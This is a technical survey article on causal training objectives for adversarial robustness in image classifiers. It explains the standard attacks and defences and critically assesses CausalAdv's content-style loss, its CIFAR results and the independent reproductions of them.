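# Causal training objectives for adversarial robustness: distribution alignment, style invariance and information bottlenecks

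## Adversarial training and the content–style picture

Causal training objectives are loss functions for image classifiers. They are based on the assumption that two groups of causes produce an image: content, such as the shape of an animal, which determines the label, and style, such as texture, colour or background, which does not. A classifier that relies on style can be right for the wrong reason, so several groups of researchers have proposed extra loss terms to discourage this. They report that the resulting classifiers are more robust to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

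Adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples, attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. It makes no causal assumption. A causal loss term is worth including only if it adds to what adversarial training achieves.

### Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

Take an image x, stored as pixel values between 0 and 1, with correct label y. An adversarial example is a nearby image x′ that the classifier f puts in some other class:

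$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

Here f_k(x′) is the probability the classifier assigns to class k, and d is the number of pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm, written with double bars, is the largest change to any single pixel value, which the perturbation budget ε caps. Most experiments in this literature use CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. With this budget, an attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

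Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. The attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one, and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and m = 0.1, each pixel contributes about 0.003 on average, yet the total rises by 9.6. If ε and m stay fixed, the rise grows in proportion to the number of pixel values.

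Neural networks are not linear, but treating them as roughly linear around a given image gives a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

L is the training loss, usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class), and θ denotes the network's weights. The gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value raises the loss, and FGSM changes each pixel in that direction by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in a single step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate to 89.4% using FGSM with ε = 0.25.

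Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

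That conjecture is shaky where cross-entropy is the loss. When a network gives its correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks to almost nothing, and rounding can make it exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks on a different loss, which works on the logits: the raw class scores u₁, …, u_K that the network computes before turning them into probabilities. The version in common use for untargeted attacks, known as the C&W loss, is the margin

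$$\max_{i \neq y} u_i - u_y$$

which is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one. The original attack looked for the smallest perturbation that works. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes it as the squared distance from x plus a constant times a margin loss, with a search over the constant. Mądry and colleagues instead ran PGD on the margin loss at a fixed budget and called that CW. Two results under the name "C&W" may therefore come from quite different attacks.

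A single attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. The defence's robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved version of PGD on cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the paper's full set of attacks. PGD found few adversarial examples because the scale of the logits made almost every entry of the gradient zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no classification, made PGD effective again. This problem is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead the attack to them.

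The full set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which it halves when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR is the same procedure on a margin loss divided by a gap between logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
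- Square Attack needs no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 of the models, it was more than ten percentage points lower.

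Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists, and that a stronger attack may find one that AutoAttack's four attacks missed. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, sometimes find such perturbations.

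### Training on the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM images. On MNIST this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or above, so the direction of the perturbation matters and its size alone does little. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large budgets learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD, a stronger attack.

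Their own method puts PGD inside the training loop. It approximately solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the loss on each training image. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, each training step runs seven PGD steps of size 2/255, with ε = 8/255, and then updates the weights using the perturbed images. If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the budget could succeed. In practice, PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and the loss on CIFAR-10 remains large. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With normal training, the same architecture reached 95.2%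 on clean images.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) starts from the loss in clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. It splits robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. In a toy example where the two conflict, x is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

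Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean images. The second looks for the perturbed image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean one, and penalizes that difference, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It never consults the label. With cross-entropy for L, the second term equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions plus the entropy of f(x), which the attacker cannot change. For two distributions P and Q over the labels, the KL divergence is

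$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when P and Q agree and grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that P considers likely.

The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between the two goals. With a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.01% clean and 44.68% robust accuracy at 1/λ = 1, and 81.72% clean and 50.64% robust accuracy at 1/λ = 5. A larger network with 1/λ = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% robust accuracy for the model released by Mądry and colleagues. The same comparison illustrates the trouble with the name C&W, because an attack listed under it left the TRADES network at 81.24% accuracy and so hardly worked.

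The second term of the TRADES loss is an alignment term, which penalizes differences between a model's behaviour on natural and adversarial images. This term needs no causal graph. If a causal method's loss also aligns the two sets of predictions, its gains may come from that alignment alone.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely hurts accuracy on test images, but in adversarial training it can lower robust accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test set. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on adversarial training images kept going down. They called this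 robust overfitting and also found it on three other datasets and in their rerun of TRADES, where robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) with the best robust accuracy and discarding later ones. Choosing it by test accuracy leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues also chose one by its accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images. That checkpoint reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint. They also tried weight penalties and two forms of data augmentation, but none of these, when trained to convergence, did better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, brought a significant further gain.

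Most of the apparent progress since 2017 also disappears when plain PGD training is stopped early. At its best checkpoint, plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, slightly above the 56.6% published for TRADES, even though its network was reported as shallower (28 layers rather than 34). The TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint, whereas the usual baseline had been trained to the end. Under AutoAttack, the released models compare as follows.

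| Released CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy reported before AutoAttack | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues (ε = 0.031) | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |

Croce and Hein evaluated existing models, so the nine-point gap between the first and last rows does not measure the effect of early stopping alone. The table still shows how misleading a comparison can be. A new loss term can seem to add several points if researchers use early stopping for their own model but not for the baseline, or if they report PGD results where others report AutoAttack. A fair test needs a baseline with the same architecture, data, training schedule and checkpoint rule, lacking only the new term.

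### Content, style and the label

The causal methods begin with a diagram. In a causal graph, each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, sort all the causes of a natural image X into content C and style S, and assume that only content affects the label Y:

C → X ← S, with C → Y

They also assume that style is independent of content, so style is independent of the label too. Across the whole population of images, knowing the style doesn't help predict the label, but it can help once the image is known.

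A hypothetical dataset contains equal numbers of horse and zebra photographs. In half the photographs of each animal, sunlight through a slatted fence casts striped shadows on it. A classifier detects only whether the animal looks striped, which is true of every zebra but of a horse only when it stands in these shadows.

| Content C, and so label Y | Style S | Probability beforehand | Stripes in the image X? | Probability given stripes |
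|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Slatted shadow | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Zebra | Even light | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Horse | Slatted shadow | 1/4 | Yes | 1/3 |
| Horse | Even light | 1/4 | No | 0 |

Before we know whether an image has stripes, the probability of a zebra is 1/2 in either kind of light. Among striped images, it is 1/2 in slatted shadow and 1 in even light, because shadow can also produce stripes and even light can't. The light is now informative about the label, although it doesn't affect which animal is present. This can happen whenever two independent causes share an effect and we observe the effect, but it doesn't always. For example, an image without stripes can only be a horse in even light, so learning the light adds no information about the label.

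Mutual information puts a number on such a dependence. For any two variables A and B it is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between light and label is zero before we select the striped images, and about 0.25 bits among them. Information bottleneck methods also use mutual information to measure how much a learned representation Z retains about the image.

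Zhang and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this dependence. They argue that a network that learns the association between style and label in natural images will do well on natural test images but fail when an attacker produces images in which the association is different. Two steps in this argument need support from outside the graph.

The graph allows style and label to be dependent given the image, but it does not guarantee that they are or determine how strong the dependence is. If a sharp photograph clearly shows a zebra, knowing the lighting adds nothing about the label. The dependence arises only when the evidence leaves the label uncertain. It is therefore more plausible for a network's representation Z, which may keep the stripes but lose the animal's outline, than for the full image. Linking style to pixel noise is a separate step in the argument. A change of 8/255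 per pixel value does not create a new background or texture, and Zhang and colleagues say that such perturbations hardly alter style in that sense. Their full graph treats the perturbation as a separate variable. Experiments are needed to show whether a network that depends less on background and texture also resists pixel noise.

The causal papers also disagree on the graph. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Hua, Yan and colleagues, 2022) introduces CausalIB, which uses the graph X ← S → Y, where style S is a common cause of the image X and the label Y. Its example is a dog on grass, where the network learns the grass along with the dog. In this graph, unlike CausalAdv's, style and label are dependent even without conditioning on the image. For an observable style such as background, counting how often each background occurs with each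 label in the training set would show which graph fits better. The two graphs also lead to different methods. CausalAdv tries to make the association between style and label the same on natural and adversarial images, while CausalIB tries to cut the path from style to label. Both papers based their graph on background knowledge because learning one from high-dimensional images was infeasible, and both report better robustness.

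Good results for a method are thus weak evidence that its causal graph is correct, and a plausible graph does not show that the loss term improves robustness. But experiments can test whether a loss derived from such a graph makes a model more robust than standard adversarial training does when that training is well tuned and stopped at the right time.

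## Aligning natural and adversarial distributions given style

CausalAdv turns the content–style graph into a training loss by adding a second classifier, the style head, to standard adversarial training. The style head is trained to predict the label from the part of the network's representation that the main classifier does not use. Zhang and colleagues added this head to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues to make CausalAdv-M, and to TRADES to make CausalAdv-T. The obvious baseline for each is the same method without the head.

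### The attack as an intervention

In the full causal graph, the perturbation E has three causes: the natural image X, its label Y and the network's weights θ. The attacked image is X′ = X + E. Zhang and colleagues describe how E gets its value by a mechanism,

$$E := \mathcal{M}(X, Y, \theta, U)$$

where U stands for anything else that matters, such as the random starting point of PGD. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism. A hard intervention fixes the variable at a constant, and fixing E at zero gives back the natural distribution P(X, Y). A soft intervention leaves the causes in place but swaps the mechanism. An attack is a soft intervention: the new mechanism picks the perturbation within the budget that most increases the network's loss.

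The result is the adversarial distribution, P_θ(X′, Y). It has the subscript θ because the perturbations depend on the network's weights, so each training step also changes the distribution that the network trains on. Other attacks correspond to graphs with fewer arrows. Removing the arrow from θ to E gives a black-box attack, which doesn't use the weights, and removing the arrow from X to E gives a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image.

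To find where the two distributions differ, Zhang and colleagues split each one by style s:

$$P(Y|X) = \sum_s P(s|X)\,P(Y|X,s), \qquad P_\theta(Y|X') = \sum_s P_\theta(s|X')\,P_\theta(Y|X',s)$$

The earlier example of horses and zebras illustrates the factors. A striped image has a 2/3 chance of slatted shadow, where a zebra is as likely as a horse, and a 1/3 chance of even light, where the animal must be a zebra. The chance of a zebra is therefore 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. Suppose an attacker perturbs the photographs of horses in even light so that the stripe detector responds to them too. Every photograph then registers as striped, and the chance of a zebra in even light drops from 1 to 1/2. A classifier that had learned to answer "zebra" for stripes in even light is now right about only half of such images.

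In this example both factors change, since the chance of shadow given stripes also falls, from 2/3 to 1/2. Zhang and colleagues argue that an imperceptible perturbation hardly alters style, so they set P(s|X) aside and attribute adversarial vulnerability to P(Y|X,s), the association between label and style given the image.

The conclusion does not follow from the expansion. The same equation holds for any variable in place of style, including the day of the week the photograph was taken, so it does not show that style in particular is the source of the problem. The argument from imperceptibility also applies to the true label. A person looking at the perturbed photograph sees the same light and the same animal, so if the perturbation is too small to change the style factor, it should also be too small to change the true label given style. The network's estimate of the label does change sharply,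 but that could happen for reasons unrelated to style.

### From distributions to cross-entropy

The training objective penalizes disagreement between the two distributions, both overall and within each style:

$$\min_\theta \; d\big(P(Y|X),\, P_\theta(Y|X')\big) + \lambda_S\, \mathbb{E}_s\, d\big(P(Y|X,s),\, P_\theta(Y|X',s)\big)$$

Here d measures the distance between two distributions and λ_S is the weight on the style term. The adversarial distribution has no formula, so a network cannot minimize this directly. Zhang and colleagues relax it in several steps. They first take d to be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They then use the classifier's own prediction, Q_θ, as a stepping stone between the two distributions:

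$$d\big(P(Y|X), P_\theta(Y|X')\big) \le d\big(P_\theta(Y|X'), Q_\theta(Y|X')\big) + d\big(P(Y|X), Q_\theta(Y|X)\big)$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Zhang and colleagues replace each square root with the KL divergence itself. If every image has one certain label, the KL divergence from the labels to the classifier's predictions equals the cross-entropy loss. The first distance has now become two ordinary classification losses, one on attacked images and one on natural images, and the same steps turn the style term into two more. With f for the main classifier, g for the style head, and Ŝ and Ŝ′ for the style features of the natural and attacked image, the whole loss is

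$$\min_{\theta,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(X'),Y\big) + \gamma L\big(f(X),Y\big) + \lambda_S\Big(L\big(g(\hat S'),Y\big) + \beta L\big(g(\hat S),Y\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Setting λ_S and γ to zero leaves only the loss on attacked images, which is PGD training. TRADES also sets λ_S to zero, but it keeps γ above zero and replaces the label Y in the first term with the network's own prediction on the natural image, f(X). With these "soft targets", the first term compares two predictions, and dividing everything by γ gives the TRADES loss with a weight of 1/γ on that comparison. CausalAdv-M adds the style terms to PGD training by using γ = 0 with λ_S above zero, and CausalAdv-T adds them to the soft-target version. β is 1 throughout.

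Zhang and colleagues present these special cases as a sign that their method is similar in spirit to established ones. The cases also show that little of the loss depends on the causal analysis. Without the style terms, the loss reduces to a defence that others had derived with no causal graph, so any causal contribution has to come from the style head.

Two steps in the relaxation are loose. The inequality that uses the intermediate distribution holds if every distribution in it describes the same input. In training, though, X′ is a perturbed copy of X, so the bound needs a third term for the distance between the classifier's predictions on the two images. TRADES penalizes this distance, but CausalAdv-M has no term for it. Dropping the square roots also matters at small KL divergences, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference is small unless the divergence is extremely large.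 At a KL divergence of 0.02, the square-root term is 0.1, five times as much. Below 0.5, the replacement is smaller than the term it replaces, so the loss is no longer an upper bound on the distance.

### The style head

The style terms require a measurement of style in each image and an average over infinitely many possible styles. Neither is available, so CausalAdv derives substitutes for both from the network's last layer.

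Let Z be the representation that the network computes just before classifying. In a ResNet-18, Z has 512 numbers. The main classifier multiplies Z by a weight matrix W_c to get the logits, and CausalAdv treats these logits as the estimate of content. With ten classes, W_c reads at most ten directions in the 512-dimensional space. The style head reads from the remainder through another matrix, W_s, chosen as an orthogonal complement of W_c. The estimated style is

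$$\hat S = W_s Z + \sigma n$$

where n is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. The noise stands in for the variety of styles an image might have had.

The orthogonality is meant to reproduce the independence of content and style in the graph. If M is the covariance matrix of Z, the covariance between estimated style and estimated content is W_s M W_cᵀ, so choosing W_s to make this zero leaves them uncorrelated. Zero correlation implies independence if the variables are jointly Gaussian, but usually not otherwise.

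Averaging over the noise would normally take many random samples, but a linear style head allows a shortcut. Let w_j be its weight vector for class j, and let μ = W_s Z be the style features before the noise. The cross-entropy for the correct class y is log Σ_j exp((w_j − w_y)ᵀŜ). Jensen's inequality moves the average inside the logarithm, which can only increase the result. The average of the exponential of a Gaussian variable has a known formula, e raised to its mean plus half its variance. Together these give

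$$\mathbb{E}\,L\big(g(\hat S), y\big) \;\le\; \log \sum_j \exp\Big((w_j - w_y)^\top \mu + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|w_j - w_y\|^2\Big)$$

where the double bars now denote ordinary Euclidean length. The right-hand side is a normal cross-entropy loss in which every wrong class gets a bonus. The bonus grows with the noise and with the difference between the two classes' weights.

In a two-class example, the correct class leads by a logit margin of 2, σ² = 1 and the squared weight difference is 2. Without noise, the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, for a loss of 0.127. The bonus is ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, which cuts the margin from 2 to 1. The probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 and the loss rises to 0.313. The true average loss over the noise, computed numerically, is about 0.24, so the bound overstates how much the noise raises the loss but is right that the loss increases.

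The bonus also stops the head from lowering its loss by becoming more confident. In an ordinary classifier, doubling the weights in this example would double the margin to 4 and raise the probability to 0.982. Here it also quadruples the bonus to 4, which cancels the margin and leaves the probability at 0.5. To lower the loss, the head has to find a better direction in the style features, or the network has to produce style features that separate the classes more widely.

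### Whether the loss removes reliance on style

CausalAdv's style terms are smallest when the style features predict the correct label on both natural and attacked images. A loss meant to remove label information from the style features would instead penalize the style head for predicting correctly. The style terms fit the stated aim of keeping the association between style and label stable under attack, though the loss is most simply described as training a second set of features to be robust alongside the first.

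This is hard to reconcile with the causal graph, in which style is independent of the label until we condition on the image. In the horse and zebra example, someone who knows only the light can only guess, so the expected cross-entropy cannot fall below log 2, or 0.693. For CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, the limit is log 10, or 2.303. If the style head's cross-entropy falls below that, its input cannot be style as the graph defines it. In the derivation, the head receives a combined representation of the image and the style, which could capture the association between style and label given the image, but the implementation gives it only the projection of Z plus noise.

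The same difficulty applies to the independence of the two estimates. If the logits predict the label almost perfectly, style features that also predict the label must share information with the logits, so successfully training the style head removes the independence that justified its design.

The Gaussian assumption hides this conflict. If Z were Gaussian, zero correlation would guarantee independence. But the final features of a standard ResNet are averages of non-negative numbers, and training for classification clusters them by class. Two projections of clustered data can be uncorrelated yet dependent, because both reveal the cluster. The linear assumption is easier to relax, and Zhang and colleagues did so by replacing the linear head with a small neural network. Their main results come from this non-linear head, for which the closed-form bound no longer holds.

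Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that networks can predict labels from style. In that experiment, networks trained on images with incorrect labels still did well on natural test images. This suggests that images contain predictive features that people ignore. But features that predict the label on their own are correlated with it, and Zhang and colleagues' graph rules out such a correlation for style.

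It is easier to see how the style head could help as an auxiliary task. If W_s and W_c are orthogonal in the ordinary sense, changing Z to reduce the style head's loss leaves the logits unchanged, so the head can influence the main classifier only through the earlier layers, which the two share. Training those layers to support two predictions under attack instead of one may well regularize them. This explanation does not depend on the second prediction being about style.

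*Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness* (Ness, Marijan and Bose, 2023) examines what the style features contain. It compares a ResNet-18 version of CausalAdv, adapted from the released code, with three other causal models. Dependence is measured by distance correlation, which is at most 1 and is zero only for independent variables. On CIFAR-10, CausalAdv's content and style features had a low distance correlation of 0.155. The correlation between its style features and the image itself was also low, at 0.092, against 0.441 to 0.808 for the other models. A decoder trained to reconstruct each image from its style features did only about 1.5% better than one given a constant input. Features that recorded background, colour and texture should help much more with reconstruction. CausalAdv's style and content features may be nearly independent only because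 the style features carry so little information.

Across four models and three datasets, Ness and colleagues found that models with better-separated features lost less accuracy under attack (r = −0.82), which they take as strong evidence that separating causes helps robustness. But the comparison has only twelve points, and only two of the four models used adversarial training. CAMA, which did not, had a small drop on CIFAR-10 partly because its clean accuracy was just 35.1%. The correlation between separation and robust accuracy itself was 0.43 and not statistically significant.

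Reviewers raised a similar doubt about CAMA, the predecessor that Zhang and colleagues call most relevant to their own work. In the public NeurIPS meta-review, the meta-reviewer accepted *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced CAMA, but found its causal aspect "somewhat decorative" and agreed that one could remove essentially all the causal notions. The objection also applies to CausalAdv, whose loss makes sense as adversarial training with an extra, noisy classifier. A control could test this by replacing W_s with a random projection, or giving the extra classifier all of Z, and checking whether the gain remains. Zhang and colleagues ran no such control.

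They sorted test images into ten groups by how much the attack changed the network's prediction, and found CausalAdv-M more robust than PGD training on the images with the largest changes. But a large change in prediction is nearly the same thing as a successful attack, so this result shows that the method helps on difficult images without showing that style is the reason. Changing the texture or background of the images would test the role of style more directly.

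### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Zhang and colleagues measured the gain in robust accuracy by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using ten-step PGD to generate the training attacks, and testing it with ε = 8/255. They report results for the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and for the last one. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | C&W, 20 steps |
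|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Best | 83.56 | 51.92 | 51.00 |
| CausalAdv-M | Best | 80.42 | 54.44 | 52.51 |
| TRADES | Best | 81.39 | 53.64 | 51.39 |
| CausalAdv-T | Best | 81.22 | 54.55 | 52.95 |
| PGD training | Last | 84.65 | 46.38 | 46.73 |
| CausalAdv-M | Last | 83.72 | 51.82 | 50.93 |
| TRADES | Last | 82.91 | 52.80 | 51.27 |
| CausalAdv-T | Last | 81.62 | 53.64 | 52.70 |

CausalAdv-M's most impressive advantage over PGD training is at the last checkpoint, where it is 5.4 points more robust under PGD attack. But the best checkpoint of PGD training, which early stopping would select, comes within 0.2 points of CausalAdv-M's last checkpoint on all three measures, with no style head and less training.

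With early stopping for both, CausalAdv-M gains 2.5 points under PGD and 1.5 under C&W, and loses 3.1 points of clean accuracy. The robust gains are well above the reported run-to-run spread of about 0.2 points, but much of this looks like the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Plain TRADES shows a similar pattern, gaining 1.7 points under PGD, though only 0.4 under C&W, and losing 2.2 points of clean accuracy. The trade-off is a less likely explanation for the results of CausalAdv-T, which improves on TRADES by 0.9 points under PGD and 1.6 under C&W and loses only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. With a lower style weight of 0.2, it beats TRADES on all three measures by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

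The size of the gain depends on details that the causal argument does not settle. The linear head for which Zhang and colleagues derived the bound does worse than the non-linear one, and so does the loss that keeps the square roots, at least under PGD. These are the results at the best checkpoint:

| Version of CausalAdv-M | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Gain over PGD training | C&W, 20 steps |
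|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline version, non-linear head | 80.42 | 54.44 | +2.52 | 52.51 |
| Linear head | 80.68 | 53.36 | +1.44 | 51.41 |
| Square roots kept | 80.03 | 52.98 | +1.06 | 52.72 |

The versions closest to the derivation kept about half of the gain under PGD. With the linear head, the gain under C&W shrank to 0.4 points.

The weight on the style terms, λ_S, has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tried five values between 0.2 and 2. For CausalAdv-M on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD ranged from 53.16% to 54.44%, and the main result uses the best value, 1. All five beat PGD training, so the improvement does not depend on one particular value, but the gain is about 1.5 points for a typical value and 2.5 for the best. CausalAdv-T is more sensitive to λ_S. At λ_S = 2, its clean accuracy drops to 74.42% and its robust accuracy to 52.07%, below that of TRADES.

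Results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. At the best checkpoints, CausalAdv-M raised accuracy under PGD from 25.15% to 27.62%, but plain TRADES reached 27.91% and CausalAdv-T reached 28.57%. Zhang and colleagues also credit their method with reducing robust overfitting, but the style head did not do so consistently. When they added it to PGD training, the drop in accuracy from best to last checkpoint shrank from 5.5 points to 2.6 on CIFAR-10 but grew from 3.5 points to 4.3 on CIFAR-100. With TRADES as the base, the drop on CIFAR-100 shrank from 1.1 points to 0.1.

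### Stronger attacks

The tests so far used 20 PGD steps of size 0.8/255. Together, these steps can move a pixel by at most 16/255, just enough to cross the permitted range once, so the attack can do little to correct a bad starting point. Running 100 steps against the last checkpoint of CausalAdv-M cut its accuracy from 51.82% to 48.05%.

Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring, because stronger attacks should succeed more often, and with gradient masking they sometimes don't. But it also means that 20 steps were too few to find nearly all the adversarial examples PGD can reach. Another 80 steps lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, which is more than CausalAdv-M's 2.5-point lead at the best checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues give no 100-step result for PGD training, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the lead would remain.

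The adaptive attack maximizes the entire CausalAdv loss, including the style terms, but leaves accuracy at 51.68%, only 0.14 points lower than under the ordinary attack. The style head plays no part in the final prediction, so an attacker trying to change it gains nothing by also fooling the style head, and may waste part of a limited budget doing so. The small drop mainly shows that this was a poor way to strengthen the attack. Running PGD for longer lowered accuracy far more.

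The black-box test is weak for a different reason. Accuracy was 83.65% under black-box PGD and 83.72% on clean images, so the perturbations had almost no effect. A black-box attack exposes gradient masking when it succeeds where the white-box attack fails, and this one was too weak to have a real chance of doing so.

AutoAttack is a much better test. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a larger network, WRN-34-10 (a 34-layer residual network with layers ten times the usual width), trained on CIFAR-10. Adding the style head raised robust accuracy from 49.58% to 51.56% for PGD training and from 52.46% to 54.09% for TRADES. The gains on the same network under 20-step PGD were 1.5 and 0.7 points, so the improvement did not shrink under the stronger attack. This is the paper's best evidence that the robustness gain from the style head is real.

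These results do not show that the causal term beats the alternatives. Under AutoAttack, plain TRADES is 0.9 points ahead of CausalAdv-M, and hypersphere embedding, a normalization method with no causal term, reached 53.74%, within 0.4 points of CausalAdv-T. The PGD baseline of 49.58% is also nearly four points below the AutoAttack accuracy of the early-stopped model that Rice and colleagues released, although their training setup was different. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* warns that neglected training settings can shift robust accuracy enough for researchers to misattribute the effect to the method. A two-point gain is small enough that such settings could explain it.

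### Independent tests

Other groups have since tested CausalAdv, and their results neither confirm nor refute the published gains. In the comparison by Ness and colleagues, it had the highest average accuracy under attack of the four causal models on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was 80.5%, close to the original result, and it averaged 45.4% over seven attacks. That average isn't comparable to the published 54.44%, because four of the seven attacks limited the total Euclidean size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. Ness and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy on held-out images, which tends to favour late checkpoints that have already lost robustness. The only other adversarially trained model in the comparison, DICE, averaged 39.7%. The comparison did not include plain PGD training or TRADES, so it does not measure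 what the style head adds.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group, report far lower robust accuracy in *CausalDiff*, which proposes a rival defence. Under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they report 24.36% for CausalAdv-M and 8.76% for CausalAdv-T, compared with 51.56% and 54.09% in the original paper.

These numbers more likely reflect a failed reproduction than evidence that CausalAdv destroys most of the robustness of the methods it builds on. The CausalAdv-M that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 70.22%, fifteen points below the published WRN-34-10, so it was evidently not an equivalent model. Their CausalAdv-T had a normal clean accuracy of 83.71%, but its robust accuracy of 8.76% is well below what adversarial training usually achieves, with or without a style head. They do not explain how they trained or obtained either model. To find out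 whether the method or the reproduction is at fault, one could train CausalAdv-T from the released code, once as published and once with λ_S set to zero, and run AutoAttack on both. This would also provide the matched baseline that both independent tests lack.

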